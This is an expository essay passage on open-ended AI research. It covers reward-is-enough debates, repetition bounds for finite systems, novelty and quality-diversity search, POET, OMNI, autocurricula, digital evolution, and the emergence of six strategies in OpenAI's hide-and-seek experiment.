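Several critics disagree with Silver and colleagues. TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence* (2021) calls the claim so vague that it is almost meaningless and criticises its proponents for repeating it instead of giving specific evidence. This is too harsh on the examples but fair about one step of the argument. If the highest reward in a complex world requires many abilities, then whatever earns that reward has those abilities. That is close to true by definition, and it does not show that any learner will acquire them. The pebble collector may settle on the nearest beach and never discover quarrying, because the first years of building a quarry yield no pebbles. Silver and colleagues offer no guarantee about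 how much experience an agent would need, and they acknowledge that someone could construct environments in which learning fails.

Glukhov (2022), in *Reward is not enough*, rejects the explanation more broadly, including for knowledge, language and evolution. *Scalar reward is not enough* (2021) objects to relying on a single number. Silver and colleagues regard methods that keep several objectives separate as solutions to special cases, but this critique disputes that a single cumulative reward is the more general formulation.

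The forum essay *Reward Is Not Enough* gives an example of how using a single reward can go wrong. The obvious way to make a bird learn to sing is to give it a higher reward for a better song. But the same reward also affects how the bird decides to divide its time between practising and foraging. A beginner sings badly, so it gets the least encouragement to practise when it needs practice most.

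This is a difficulty for anyone building a learner with a single internal reward. It is a weaker objection to the claim that a single *outer* criterion is enough, because birds do learn to sing, and natural selection could have given them several internal rewards that together serve reproduction. Silver and colleagues allow for an agent's internal reward to differ from the goal it was designed to serve.

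### The case from foundation models

Hughes and colleagues make a more specific proposal, to put *foundation models* inside a loop that generates hypotheses, tests them against some source of evidence and builds on whatever survives. Foundation models, such as language models, are large networks trained on very broad data. Hughes and colleagues observe that no system built so far is both open-ended and general. Foundation models are general but not open-ended, because a model trained on a fixed dataset will eventually stop surprising an observer who can learn that dataset. But these models have learned a good deal about what people find interesting, so they can suggest sensible variations on an existing design and pick out results that deserve a second look.

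The proposal depends on the loop. They argue that a dataset collected beforehand would be unlikely to teach the same skill, because people seldom keep neat records of how ideas and inventions came about. They sketch four overlapping ways to build the loop: reinforcement learning, models that give themselves feedback, automatic generation of tasks, and evolutionary search over text or code.

Hughes and colleagues also claim that open-endedness is essential to superhuman AI. By definition, a superhuman system would do a wide range of tasks better than any person. People keep making discoveries, so a system that outdid them at this would have to keep producing results that are new and learnable. This argument supports the need for open-endedness over some period, but not for ever. A system that overtook every living scientist, kept making discoveries for a century and then stopped would still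 have been superhuman, and it would fit their own category of finite open-endedness.

A frame's width is hard to define because it depends on more than the number of possibilities. AdA's novelty levelled off after about a month despite its 25 billion task variants. Air Street Press' *2025 is the year of open-endedness* (2025), a report of a talk by Edward Hughes, puts the number at $10^{40}$. If that count is right, AdA's progress slowed with nearly all of the tasks untried, since no agent could attempt more than a tiny fraction of them in a month. Most of the variants presumably offered it nothing new to learn.

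### Why every finite system repeats itself

There is a strict mathematical limit on what a fixed frame can do. A system with $n$ bits of memory has $2^n$ possible states. If a fixed rule determines each state from the one before and nothing enters from outside, the system must repeat a state within $2^n$ steps, because by then it has passed through $2^n + 1$ states, counting the first. The same state always has the same successor, so from then on the system loops.

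With $n = 3$ there are eight states. A counter that runs from 000 up to 111 and starts again takes eight steps to return to its starting state, which is the most any rule can take. Many rules repeat a state sooner. For example, a rule that sends every state to 000 stays there from the first step on.

With $n = 300$, or about 38 bytes of memory, there are about $2 \times 10^{90}$ states. A leading supercomputer, taking roughly $10^{18}$ steps a second, would need about $5 \times 10^{54}$ times the present age of the universe to run through them. Most rules loop sooner than the counter does, but a rule picked at random would still take about $1.8 \times 10^{45}$ steps on average to repeat a state. At that speed, this would take about four billion times the age of the universe.

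The bound holds even for a program that rewrites itself, because the program is part of the $n$ bits. Adding randomness means the system no longer has to repeat a fixed cycle, but it still has finitely many states. In practice, though, nobody will ever reach the bound, and it applies equally to an organism with finitely many distinguishable states. It also has little to do with improvement, since the 300-bit counter avoids repetition for as long as is mathematically possible without producing anything of value.

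### Cellular automata with changing rules

Adams, Zenil and colleagues (2016) use this bound as a benchmark in *Formal Definitions of Unbounded Evolution and Innovation Reveal Universal Mechanisms*. They work with elementary cellular automata, which are rows of cells that each hold a 0 or a 1. A cell's next value depends on its present value and those of its two neighbours. A rule assigns an output to each of the eight possible triplets, so there are $2^8 = 256$ rules.

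They divide a system into an "organism" and an "environment" and define two properties of the organism. It shows *unbounded evolution* if its sequence of states, or its sequence of rules, does not repeat within $2^w$ steps, where $w$ is its width in cells. It shows *innovation* if no isolated automaton of the same width running a single fixed rule could produce its sequence of states. They call the organism open-ended if it meets both conditions.

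The experiments compared three ways of changing the organism's rule at every step:

- **Own state and environment.** For each triplet present in the organism, the program compares how common it is there and in the environment. If it is at least as common in the organism, the rule's output for that triplet flips. In one worked example only the triplet 101 qualified, and this turned rule 30 into rule 62.
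- **Environment alone.** The eight cells of the environment directly spell out the organism's next rule.
- **Noise.** Each of the eight outputs flips with a probability of one half.

Nearly all the organisms were innovative, apart from the smallest ones of the first kind, but far fewer were unbounded as well. The percentages of sampled runs that met both conditions were:

| Width | Own state, environment of equal width | Own state, environment 2.5 times as wide | Environment alone | Noise |
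|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.02 | 28.14 | 42.47 | 7.42 |
| 4 | 0.38 | 9.65 | 11.54 | 1.05 |
| 5 | 3.41 | 8.64 | 10.43 | 2.76 |
| 6 | 0.03 | 5.82 | 0.27 | 0.0052 |
| 7 | 1.06 | 5.34 | 0.7 | 0.00047 |

At a width of three, copying the environment worked best. At a width of eight, Adams and colleagues found no open-ended runs with either copying or noise. When the rule depended on the organism's own state, the percentage of open-ended runs fell less, and larger environments raised it. Adams and colleagues conclude that only this mechanism scales, and they suggest that understanding open-endedness may require giving up the separation between states and fixed laws. The trend is suggestive, but it covers five very small widths, and the results for equal widths vary irregularly.

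Fixed rules scored zero in this study, but the two definitions guarantee that result. An isolated automaton with a fixed rule repeats within $2^w$ steps, so it is never unbounded. Part of a larger fixed-rule automaton can go longer without repeating, but Adams and colleagues' definition does not count it as innovative. The "changing" rules are also updated by a fixed procedure. For an organism of width seven with an environment of the same width, the organism's cells, its current rule and the environment's cells add up to $7 + 8 + 7 = 22$ bits, so the whole system must repeat within $2^{22}$, or about 4.2 million, steps. The organism counts as unbounded because it goes more than $2^7 = 128$ steps without repeating. Adams and colleagues accept that only part of a larger system can be open-ended in their sense. The experiments therefore show that a fixed law can contain a part whose local rules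 change, as defenders of wide frames would expect, but not that open-endedness needs laws that really change.

### Progress that no program can predict

Hernández-Orozco and colleagues drop the assumption of finite memory. A system with infinitely many states never has to repeat one, and even a program that prints every string in order passes a weak test of open-endedness. They therefore define *strong* open-ended evolution, in which complexity keeps reaching new maximums and does not fall much in between.

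Their measures of complexity give random strings a low score. One of them, *sophistication*, splits a near-shortest description of an object into a program that captures the object's structure and a remainder that is noise, and counts only the length of the program. They call a state adapted if a short program can recover a description of the environment from that state.

If a system with computable rules keeps adapting to a changing, computable environment, and its adapted states show strong open-ended evolution, then no program can compute when those states will occur, or even list infinitely many of those times. Roughly, this is because if a program could, anyone could describe the millionth adapted state by giving that program, the system's rules and the number one million. In descriptions of later states, only the number would get longer, but most large numbers are patternless, and patternless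 digits don't count as structure. Complexity would therefore keep dropping back to roughly the size of the rules, which is incompatible with strong open-endedness.

This seems to count against fixed evaluators. If a fixed program could always decide whether the system is adapted, it could check each moment in turn and list all the times when the system is adapted. A closed, deterministic system therefore cannot be strongly open-ended by these measures if such a program exists for it.

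However, the computation used to produce an object adds almost nothing to its score on these measures. A champion chess network produced by a short training program scores barely higher than the program, although it plays far better than the untrained network. Charles Bennett's logical depth does reflect long computation, because it measures the time needed to compute an object from a near-shortest description. Hernández-Orozco and colleagues have not extended their theorem to logical depth, and they note that Bennett's method for generating deep strings seems to conflict with their conjecture that similar limits hold for every adequate measure. The theorem therefore does not rule out a system becoming steadily more capable under a fixed test.

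It does give the biologists' claim about unlistable possibilities a precise counterpart. A system can follow computable rules even though no program can list its successes in advance. But this is only a necessary condition for strong open-endedness, and Hernández-Orozco and colleagues do not present a computable system that is strongly open-ended. Their example would require knowing which programs eventually halt, which no computer can work out in general.

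### Expressible and reachable

The main objection to the universality argument is that a system may be able to express a program and still never find it. There are $2^n$ strings of $n$ bits, so each extra bit doubles the number of candidates. If a computer had tested $10^{18}$ programs a second since the Big Bang, it would by now have finished all those of up to about 117 bits. That is less than 15 characters of ordinary text, and useful programs are usually much longer.

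The objection succeeds against blind enumeration, but the count exaggerates the difficulty for other kinds of search, partly because many different programs do the same job and partly because a search can build on partial success. A search for one particular 300-bit program faces $2 \times 10^{90}$ candidates if the test detects only the complete program. If the test shows when each block of ten bits is right, the search needs at most 30,720 trials, because there are 30 blocks with 1,024 possibilities each. With blocks of 100 bits, the maximum rises to about $4 \times 10^{30}$. The difficulty depends less on the length of the program than on the longest stretch the search has to cross without any sign that it is getting closer.

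Gregory Chaitin's mathematical model of evolution, which Hernández-Orozco and colleagues use as their example, shows how much cumulative selection can help. Random mutations alter a program, and a change survives only if the new program outputs a larger number. Chaitin proved that this process reaches its target far faster than exhaustive search. But the model relies on a test that no computer could carry out, because it requires determining which programs halt.

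Foundation models can shorten the search in practice because they propose programs that resemble ones people have found useful. In AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, language models propose changes to code and automatic tests score the results. According to Air Street Press, it found a method for multiplying matrices more efficient than any known since 1969. Blind enumeration would be very unlikely to find such a method, so the result shows that learning what plausible programs look like can help a system find ones it would otherwise miss, at least where people have supplied a reliable test. It does not show how well this works where human examples give little guidance.

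### Whether evolution had an evaluator

The appeal to evolution supports designer-fixed frames only as far as evolution resembles one. Silver and colleagues treat reproductive success as one possible reward signal, but nobody chose it and no separate test computes it. "Fitness" is biologists' summary of which organisms leave descendants.

The absence of a designer in natural evolution makes little difference in itself, because a programmer can write down the rule "whatever copies itself stays", and digital evolution experiments run on rules of this kind. How much the rule leaves open matters more. The way to win at Go depends on the opponent, but winning is always a matter of territory on the same board. In evolution, the ways to leave descendants depend on everything else that is alive, so organisms kept creating new ways to meet the same criterion. Once plants had spread across the land,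 for example, eating them became a way to succeed, and then so did eating the animals that ate plants.

Evolution is therefore much better evidence for frames with a criterion of this sort than for frames that score chess, code or answers to questions. It also doesn't show that such a frame will produce any particular result. Intelligence was never a target of natural selection, and most lineages did well without much of it. An engineer who wants an AI scientist or programmer has to add a target, and evolution is no precedent for reaching a distant target by rewarding progress towards it. Clune thinks generating tasks to train one chosen skill can work when the learner is already close to having it, but he expects it to fail for very ambitious goals.

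## The view that fixed objectives are the obstacle

Clune's doubt about very ambitious goals echoes an argument that the computer scientists Kenneth Stanley and Joel Lehman have made since 2008. They think that rewarding progress towards a distant goal often keeps a search from reaching it, because the stepping stones do not resemble the goal. *Novelty Search and the Problem with Objectives* (Lehman and Stanley, 2011) suggests that searching for a fixed objective "may ultimately limit what can be achieved". If they are right, the evaluator is the part of the frame that most needs to change.

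### Deceptive objectives

In *Abandoning Objectives*, Lehman and Stanley (2011) call an objective *deceptive* if following it leads a search away from the solution. They illustrate this with a Chinese finger trap, a woven tube that tightens when people try to pull their fingers out. To escape, people first have to push their fingers together, which seems to make things worse. A program rewarded for moving the fingers apart would keep pulling.

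They expect deception to get worse as goals become more ambitious, because it is hard to write a score that rewards the right intermediate steps when nobody knows what those steps are. A better search algorithm helps little if the score leads it in the wrong direction. In *Why Greatness Cannot Be Planned*, Stanley and Lehman give the example of rock and roll, which came out of jazz and blues even though nobody in the early twentieth century was trying to invent it.

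Examples like this are easy to find after the fact. They leave out the aimless projects that led nowhere and the goals that people reached by aiming at them. AlphaZero, for instance, succeeded with a single fixed objective, although self-play kept wins within reach, so the score stayed informative. The argument is most convincing for goals where nobody can write a score that rises with progress.

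### Novelty search

Lehman and Stanley's alternative, *novelty search*, drops the objective and rewards candidates for behaving differently from earlier ones. It works as follows:

1. The program describes each candidate's behaviour in a few numbers. For a robot in a maze, these can be the coordinates of the place where it stops.
2. It measures how far this description lies from the most similar behaviours in the current population and in an archive of earlier discoveries.
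3. The candidates with the most unusual behaviour produce offspring, which are slightly altered copies.
4. A candidate whose novelty exceeds a threshold enters the archive permanently, so the search has less reason to return to places it has already been.

The novelty score is called sparseness. For a behaviour $x$ it is

$$\rho(x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \mathrm{dist}(x, \mu_i),$$

where $\mu_1, \ldots, \mu_k$ are the $k$ nearest earlier behaviours and $\mathrm{dist}$ measures the difference between two behaviours. The maze experiment used squared distance. With $k = 3$, a robot that stops 1, 2 and 3 units from its nearest predecessors scores $(1 + 4 + 9)/3 \approx 4.7$. A robot that stops 10, 11 and 12 units away scores about 122.

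Simple ways of being different soon run out, so this search differs from trying everything at random. The first two-legged robots in a simulation all fall over, and the search rewards each new way of falling. Eventually, a robot can only do something new by staying upright.

In the maze experiment, a small neural network steered a simulated robot that could sense nearby walls and the direction of the goal. Lehman and Stanley used the same evolutionary algorithm throughout and changed only the reward. One version rewarded robots for stopping close to the goal in a straight line, another rewarded novelty, and a control gave out rewards at random. Each run could test up to 250,000 robots. The hard maze had dead ends that led close to the goal, so a successful robot had to head for places that the first version scored as worse. The numbers of runs that solved each maze were:

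| Maze | Novelty | Closeness to goal | Random reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 40 of 40 | 40 of 40 | 21 of 40 |
| Hard | 39 of 40 | 3 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
| Hard, two outer walls removed | 5 of 100 | 2 of 100 | not tested |

On the medium maze, novelty search needed about 18,000 robots on average, while rewarding closeness to the goal needed about 56,000. On the hard maze, rewarding closeness worked no better than rewarding robots at random. In 50 runs of a walking task, the best two-legged robots from novelty search covered an average of 4.04 metres in 15 seconds, against 2.88 metres for robots bred to walk far.

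The result of the comparison depends partly on which objective novelty search is compared with. A score based on the remaining distance around the walls would have guided the robots much better than straight-line distance. But writing that score requires knowing the route, and Lehman and Stanley argue that nobody knows the route to an ambitious goal.

The last row of the table fits this view less well. With two outer walls removed, robots could score as novel by moving into empty space in slightly different directions, without learning anything about mazes. Novelty search had worked on the enclosed maze partly because the walls left robots few ways to behave differently.

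### Keeping the best of each kind

Novelty search rewards finding new behaviours, but not improving them once found. *Quality-diversity search* rewards both. Its designers divide the possible behaviours into kinds, called niches, and an archive keeps the best candidate found so far in each. The program alters one of these candidates, tests the new version in other niches as well as the original one, and puts it in the archive wherever it beats the current holder.

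*Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)* (Wang, Lehman and colleagues, 2019) describes an earlier system of this type, the Innovation Engine, which evolved pictures. The system had one niche for each class of object an image-recognition network could distinguish, and a picture's score in a niche was the network's confidence that it belonged to that class. Pictures that scored well in one class often had ancestors that had scored best in seemingly unrelated classes. A search that selected only for the final class would have discarded those ancestors.

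Quality-diversity search therefore does not abandon objectives. It pursues many of them at once and lets a candidate switch from one to another.

### POET

In *Open-endedness*, a 2017 essay published by O'Reilly, Stanley, Lehman and Lisa Soros wrote that no evolutionary algorithm had yet shown even a hint of nature's creative potential. One likely reason was that the environment stayed the same. A maze, for example, has a limited number of places to stop, no matter how a search explores it.

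POET, which Stanley, Lehman and Clune developed with Rui Wang at Uber, searches for environments and solutions together. Its environments are obstacle courses, and each has its own agent, a neural network that controls a simulated two-legged walker. The system starts with flat ground and repeats three operations:

- **Creating environments.** POET picks a course on which the agent already scores at least 200 and randomly changes settings such as the width of the gaps, the height of the stumps or the roughness of the ground. It then tries the agent on the new course. The course has to pass a *minimal criterion*, a score between 50 and 300, which excludes courses that are hopeless or trivial. POET gives priority to the most novel of the rest, and when the population is full the oldest course drops out.
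- **Training.** Each agent practises on its own course. The training method tries many small random changes to the network and moves it towards those that score well.
- **Transfer.** At intervals, POET tests agents on one another's courses. If a visitor does better than the resident agent, a copy of the visitor replaces it.

In one run, an agent on flat ground learned to shuffle along in a crouch. POET copied it to a new course with small stumps, where it kept tripping until it learned to stand up and jump. POET then copied the upright agent back to the flat course, where it replaced the crouching one. With the same amount of training, the crouching gait reached a score of 309 and the upright one 349. When Wang and colleagues trained the crouching agent on flat ground alone for 3,000 iterations, it never stood up.

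The researchers then took five courses that POET had created and solved, and trained new agents directly on each. An agent had to reach the end and score at least 230 to pass. The best score out of five attempts on each course ranged from 13.6 to 39.6. On a course with wide gaps, for example, the agent stopped at the first one and kept its balance until time ran out, because falling carried a 100-point penalty.

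A curriculum that began on flat ground and gradually raised the difficulty towards a chosen course often worked for the easier courses but failed on the harder ones. Without transfer, POET solved no courses in the hardest category.

These results support the claim about stepping stones, but the researchers drew the test courses from those that POET had already solved. Users cannot direct POET to solve a particular course, and Wang and colleagues say it cannot guarantee reaching one. The experiments show that a branching search solves some courses that a direct search does not, but not that it would solve a course chosen in advance. The researchers also gave the curriculum only as much computation as POET had spent on the successful line of ancestors, leaving out what POET spent on branches that contributed nothing to solving that course.

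### Language models as judges of interest

In a larger space of tasks, almost every task is new in some trivial way. A household robot could spend forever learning to arrange the same cutlery in slightly different patterns. Zhang, Lehman and colleagues (2023) argue in *OMNI* that every formula for interestingness so far has had loopholes of this sort. They instead use a language model to pick out interesting tasks, since it has learned from a great deal of writing in which people show what interests or bores them.

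OMNI first estimates *learning progress*, the recent change in the agent's success rate on each task, to find tasks of suitable difficulty. A language model then uses a list of what the agent already does well to predict which other tasks people would find interesting. OMNI makes each task predicted to be boring a thousand times less likely to come up in training.

Zhang and colleagues tested this in Crafter, a simple two-dimensional game similar to Minecraft. They mixed 15 interesting tasks with 90 boring ones, such as collecting five pieces of wood instead of one, and 1,023 that the agent always failed. They counted a task as learned if the agent succeeded at least a fifth of the time. The median numbers of tasks learned were:

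| How the system chose tasks | All tasks | Interesting tasks |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 4 | 3 |
| Learning progress | 55 | 9 |
| Learning progress and language model | 82 | 14 |

The language model did almost as well as a judge that had the researchers' own labels, which is good evidence that it can recognise pointless repetition. The result is weaker evidence that a model can spot stepping stones to something nobody has done yet, because the researchers had decided in advance which tasks were interesting.

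*OMNI-EPIC* (Faldor, Cully and colleagues, 2024) uses language models to write the environments too. One model receives a sample of tasks that earlier agents have mastered or failed and proposes a new one. Another writes code for the simulated world, the reward and the conditions for ending an attempt. A further check compares the task with the most similar ones in the archive and discards it if it is dull. Otherwise an agent trains on it, and the archive records whether the agent succeeds.

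In principle, this method could produce any task a computer can simulate, but the 2024 version wrote code for only one physics simulator, and its main demonstrations used a robot with six possible actions.

Some of the best-known work since these systems has kept the archive but brought back the objective. AlphaEvolve (2025) stores earlier programs as starting points for new ones, but ranks them using automatic tests. Researchers have also given self-modifying agents archives of their earlier versions and judged those versions by benchmark scores. *TerraLingua* (2026) comes closer to Stanley and Lehman's ideal because its simulated society has no target to reach, though in some variants the new texts were mostly noise.

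### Whether the frame is gone or has only moved

All these systems still have an evaluator that people designed. Lehman and Stanley say that a novelty measure, like an ordinary objective, "must be fitted to the domain". In the maze, they described a robot's behaviour by where it stopped, and the goal was also a place where it could stop. A search for new stopping places was therefore likely to find the goal.

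When novelty search compared behaviours by distance from the goal instead, it could treat two robots in quite different parts of the maze as the same. It then solved the hard maze in only 11 of 40 runs. The program had no target in either case, but the designers' idea of what makes two behaviours different strongly affected what it found.

POET's designers chose its score limits of 50 and 300 and the reward for walking forward. At first they also chose the terrain features that made a course count as novel. *Enhanced POET* (Wang, Lehman and colleagues, 2020) replaced these hand-picked features with a more general test. The system ranks all its agents on each course and counts the course as novel if the ranking is unusual. For instance, an agent that walks with one leg raised wastes energy and comes last on flat ground, but it may come first among tall stumps.

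This test needs no information about stumps or gaps, but the ranking still depends on a fixed score for walking. A course that required a different skill would count as new only if it changed which agents walked best.

OMNI uses a language model to choose what is interesting, and the model has its own biases. Such biases were easy to see in a simpler experiment. According to Tokyo Tech, Nicholas Guttenberg, Nathaniel Virgo and Alexandra Penn had networks compete to produce images, and compared the results using another network trained to classify photographs. Bird-like patterns appeared in the images because of how that network processes images. A language model's biases could similarly steer a search towards familiar human interests, and this would be harder to notice.

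So designers still set the frame, but instead of specifying the result they want, they specify what counts as different, good enough or interesting.

### How much a loose criterion constrains

Defenders of this approach can accept all that and reply that some criteria constrain a search much less than others. A minimal criterion accepts any candidate that is good enough, however strange, rather than ranking candidates by how closely they approach one result, as a target does. Lehman and Stanley suggest seeing natural evolution this way, with reproduction as the minimal criterion.

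One crude measure of how tight a criterion is is the share of candidates it rejects. A criterion that accepts a fraction $p$ of candidates imposes $-\log_2 p$ bits of selection, which is one bit if half of them pass and about 20 bits if one in a million does. This measure is not enough, because a test that half of all candidates pass might still reject every interesting one.

A better method is to vary the designers' choice and measure how much the results change. Lehman and Stanley did part of this by dividing the hard maze into a grid and treating all robots that stopped in the same square as identical. They tried 24 grids, from four squares up to a very fine mesh, with 40 runs each. Only 4 of the 960 runs failed to solve the maze within 500,000 robots. The precision of the description hardly mattered, but describing behaviour by distance from the goal made the results much worse.

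Wang and colleagues track a system over time by counting the new environments that it both creates and eventually solves. An environment qualifies only if it is neither too easy nor too hard for all the agents produced so far. In the original POET, this count levelled off after about 20,000 iterations. In the enhanced version, it was still rising at 60,000, although a little more slowly after 30,000.

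The terrain was probably the main cause, though the two versions also differed in other ways. The original had a short list of obstacle types, while the enhanced version used small neural networks that can generate landscapes in any amount of detail. When Wang and colleagues tried the new novelty test on the old terrain, they got about the same variety as before. They expect even the enhanced version to stop eventually, when it runs out of new obstacle courses that a walker could physically cross.

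The original POET is a problem for the claim that fixed objectives are *the* obstacle. It had no target course and a loose criterion, yet it ran out of new challenges because its search space was too small. Kevin Frans, in his notes from a workshop on open-endedness, likewise blames POET's limits on its hard-coded way of varying tasks. Nasir (2023) proposes letting another fixed part, the structure of the agents' networks, grow as the courses get harder. Loosening the evaluator removes one limit, but the search space or the learner may still impose another.

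Wang and colleagues' count is also not a neutral comparison of criteria, because it uses the minimal criterion. Widening the limits of 50 and 300 could raise the count without making the courses more interesting. A fairer experiment would keep the search space, learning rule and computation the same and change only the criterion, using a target in some runs and a minimal criterion or a language model's judgement in others. People who had not designed the system would choose a test of novelty and learnability before the runs began, then record how long each version kept producing results that passed it. Novelty search did badly in the maze without outer walls, where there were too many easy ways to be different, which suggests that the loosest criterion would not always do best.

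## Whether interacting agents keep producing new challenges

POET ran out of new obstacle courses because its designers had decided in advance how one course could differ from another. Competition between agents can avoid this limit, because every improvement by one agent gives its opponent a harder problem, so nobody has to write the tasks. The designers still fix the world and the rules of the contest. In experiments so far, agents have found challenges that nobody expected, but the contests that researchers followed for long enough usually stopped producing them.

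### Autocurricula

*Autocurricula and the Emergence of Innovation from Social Interaction* (Leibo, Hughes and colleagues, 2019) begins with a one-player game on a Go board. The player places black stones to surround as much territory as possible. The best solution is to line the edge of the board, and once a learner finds it, there is nothing left to learn. If a second player adds a white stone after each black one, the game becomes Go, which has occupied people for thousands of years on a board of the same size.

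Leibo and colleagues use *autocurriculum* to mean a sequence of challenges that learners create for one another as they adapt. In machine learning, a curriculum is normally a series of tasks that researchers arrange, and designing enough tasks is slow work, much like designing video games. Leibo and colleagues think evolution avoided this bottleneck because each species' innovations changed the conditions for the others. Early photosynthesising organisms, for example, filled the air with oxygen, which many later organisms came to depend on.

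An autocurriculum also helps with exploration. A reinforcement learner usually has to try actions that look worse than its current best in case they turn out better. But if its opponents keep changing, an agent that always takes the action that looks best will still end up in new situations, because its old best action stops working.

But the sequence can repeat, so a long record of beating the previous version doesn't prove progress. Suppose each new version of an agent trains only against the version before it, in a game like rock-paper-scissors. The first version favours rock, the second paper, the third scissors, and the fourth rock again. If each version wins 75% of its games against its predecessor, its Elo rating, which is calculated from game results, will be about 190 points higher. After 30 rounds, the rating has risen by more than 5,700 points, even though version 31 plays exactly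 as version 1 did.

The usual remedy is to train each new version against a large and varied archive of older versions. A version that favours rock then keeps playing against an old version that favours paper. This prevents the cycle but doesn't add new strategies. In rock-paper-scissors, the players should end up choosing each option a third of the time, and then neither can gain by changing. Leibo and colleagues expect games with few strategies to end in this kind of equilibrium, but think games as large as chess and Go can keep producing innovations for much longer.

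Cooperation can create challenges too. Villagers who share a fishery may agree on a limit to stop overfishing, but then somebody has to enforce it, and each villager would prefer that others do it. If they pay a guard, somebody has to check the guard. Leibo and colleagues suggest that such problems could grow in scope without end. Their evidence from simulated agents is still slight, and mostly concerns the first step, in which some agents learned to punish those who took too much.

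Adding agents does not remove the mathematical limit on finite systems. If one agent has $2^n$ possible states, two such agents have $2^{2n}$ joint states, which is still a finite number. Experiments can show whether the useful challenges run out long before the states do. Leibo and colleagues themselves ask whether autocurricula will produce enough variety, and answer "Perhaps not".

### AlphaZero and the limits of a fixed game

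AlphaZero is the best evidence that an autocurriculum can produce large gains in skill under fixed rules. Besides its results in chess, it overtook Elmo, the 2017 computer shogi champion, in less than two hours of training. The fully trained version beat Elmo 90 games to 8, with 2 draws. In Go, Silver and colleagues matched it against a copy of AlphaGo Zero that had trained for three days, and AlphaZero won 60 of 100 games.

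The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) puts the number of possible positions at about $10^{47}$ for chess and $10^{71}$ for shogi, and credits AlphaZero with first showing that a game program could be both general and strong. AlphaZero beat Stockfish at chess while examining about 80,000 positions a second, compared with Stockfish's 70 million. Its advantage came from judging which continuations were worth examining, which it had learned entirely from games against itself.

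AlphaZero's preferences also kept changing during training. Leibo and colleagues point out that some of the chess openings it played most often midway through had disappeared by the end. AlphaGo Zero rediscovered several *joseki*, the standard corner sequences of human Go, and later dropped some of them for variations of its own. This forgetting looks like progress, because the programs were also getting stronger against outside opponents.

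Still, there is a limit to what an agent can learn from playing a game with fixed rules. Many experts believe that perfect play by both sides in chess leads to a draw. If they are right, two perfect players would score 0 in every game, and they would learn nothing more from self-play. Silver and colleagues stopped training AlphaZero on chess after 700,000 steps, so nobody knows how far it was from that point, and everything it had learned was about that one game.

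### Tierra and Avida

Digital evolution removes both the fixed opponent and the explicit score. In Tierra, which the ecologist Thomas Ray built in the early 1990s, self-copying programs compete for processor time and memory, and those that copy themselves faster leave more descendants. Natural evolution has a similarly loose criterion, so Tierra is a fairer test of the analogy with nature than AlphaZero.

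Tierra soon produced parasites, which its rules did not specify. Short programs take less time to copy, so genomes shrank. Some programs then became even shorter by losing their own copying instructions and running their neighbours' instead. These parasites changed what it took for a host to survive.

Christoph Adami, Charles Ofria and C. Titus Brown built Avida in 1993. It gives programs extra processor time for performing logical operations on numbers, and researchers choose which operations earn this extra time. Programs have a NAND instruction, from which they can build every other logical operation, so the language itself rules out very little. Later versions added parasites, predators and partnerships that resemble pollination.

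One of Avida's rules for parasites limits the arms race between them and their hosts. A parasite can infect a host only if the two perform at least one operation in common. With nine operations available, there are only $2^9 = 512$ sets of operations that a host or parasite could perform. Hosts can escape by switching operations and parasites can follow them, but because infection depends only on which of these sets each one performs, their genomes may keep changing forever without creating a new kind of challenge.

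Mark Bedau and Norman Packard developed *evolutionary activity statistics* to distinguish real innovation from mere change. Their method keeps a counter for each component of an evolving system, such as each distinct genome:

1. The counter $a_i(t)$ of genome $i$ rises by one for every time step in which that genome is present. A genome that lasts a long time under competition is probably good at something.
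2. Some genomes last by luck. To see how long luck alone can preserve them, the researchers run a "neutral shadow", a copy of the system with the same rates of birth, death and mutation, in which chance decides who reproduces.
3. They pick a narrow band of counter values, from $a_0$ to $a_1$, just above what the shadow usually reaches. A genome whose counter enters this band has probably earned its survival, and has done so recently.

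New activity is the total of the counters in the band, divided by the number of different genomes present, $D(t)$:

$$A_{\text{new}}(t) = \frac{1}{D(t)} \sum_{i:\ a_0 \le a_i(t) \le a_1} a_i(t).$$

If 40 genomes are present and two have counters in the band, at 100 and 101, new activity is $201/40 \approx 5$. New activity will keep taking positive values if the system keeps producing adaptations. If the system stalls, the old genomes' counters climb past the band, no new counters enter it, and new activity falls to zero.

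The statistic does not count simple cycling as novelty, because a genome that disappears and comes back resumes its old count. But if the same strategy returns each time with a slightly different genome, the count starts again and the system can appear to innovate. Persistence is also an imperfect sign of interest, since a dull genome can last a long time.

In 1997, Bedau, Packard and colleagues applied these statistics to Evita, a world similar to Tierra, and did not find the continuing activity they saw in the history of life. Evita had no parasites and little interaction between programs, so this is only weak evidence that worlds with richer ecologies would also lack such activity. But Russell Standish later measured the complexity of Tierra's organisms and found no growth. Tierra also eventually loops or stops producing anything new.

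Roli and colleagues would blame the lack of agency. A simpler explanation for Tierra is that its world rewards little except quick copying. Once programs are short, the main thing left to exploit is other short programs. In Avida, the researchers' list of rewarded operations sets a similar limit. A Tierran program leaves behind little except copies of itself, whereas plants on Earth changed the soil, the air and the physical structure of other organisms' habitats. Nobody has shown that a richer world would be enough to keep producing new challenges, but this explanation at least suggests experiments with objects that agents can use and alter.

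### Six strategies in hide-and-seek

*Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, 2019) describes a simulated game of hide-and-seek run at OpenAI. One to three hiders and one to three seekers played in a space with walls, two ramps and three to nine boxes. Agents could move, grab objects and lock them in place. At each step, the hiders gained one point if all of them were out of sight and lost one otherwise, while the seekers received the opposite. Agents received no reward for touching the objects. The seekers could not move for the first 40% of each game, which gave the hiders time to prepare.

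Six strategies appeared in turn:

1. Seekers chased hiders, and hiders ran away.
2. After about 25 million games, hiders pushed boxes together into shelters and locked them.
3. After another 75 million, seekers moved ramps up to the shelters and jumped in.
4. Some 10 million games later, hiders took the ramps to the edge of the area and locked them there before building.
5. By 380 million games in total, seekers had learned to bring a box to a locked ramp, climb onto it and ride it to the shelter.
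6. Hiders responded by locking all the boxes before they built.

Baker and colleagues had expected the fourth strategy to be the last. "Box surfing" surprised them because it relied on a quirk of the simulation. An agent could move itself even when off the ground, and if it gripped the box beneath it, the box moved too.

This goes beyond the frame in the sense of producing unforeseen results, and it is also a clear case of a program finding a new use for an object. The simulator's physics allowed this use, but the designers who wrote the physics had not noticed it. The discovery was slow, taking roughly 270 million games after the hiders had begun locking the ramps away. But it was hardly the "blind luck" that Roli and colleagues expect, since six stages appeared in the same order in three independent runs.

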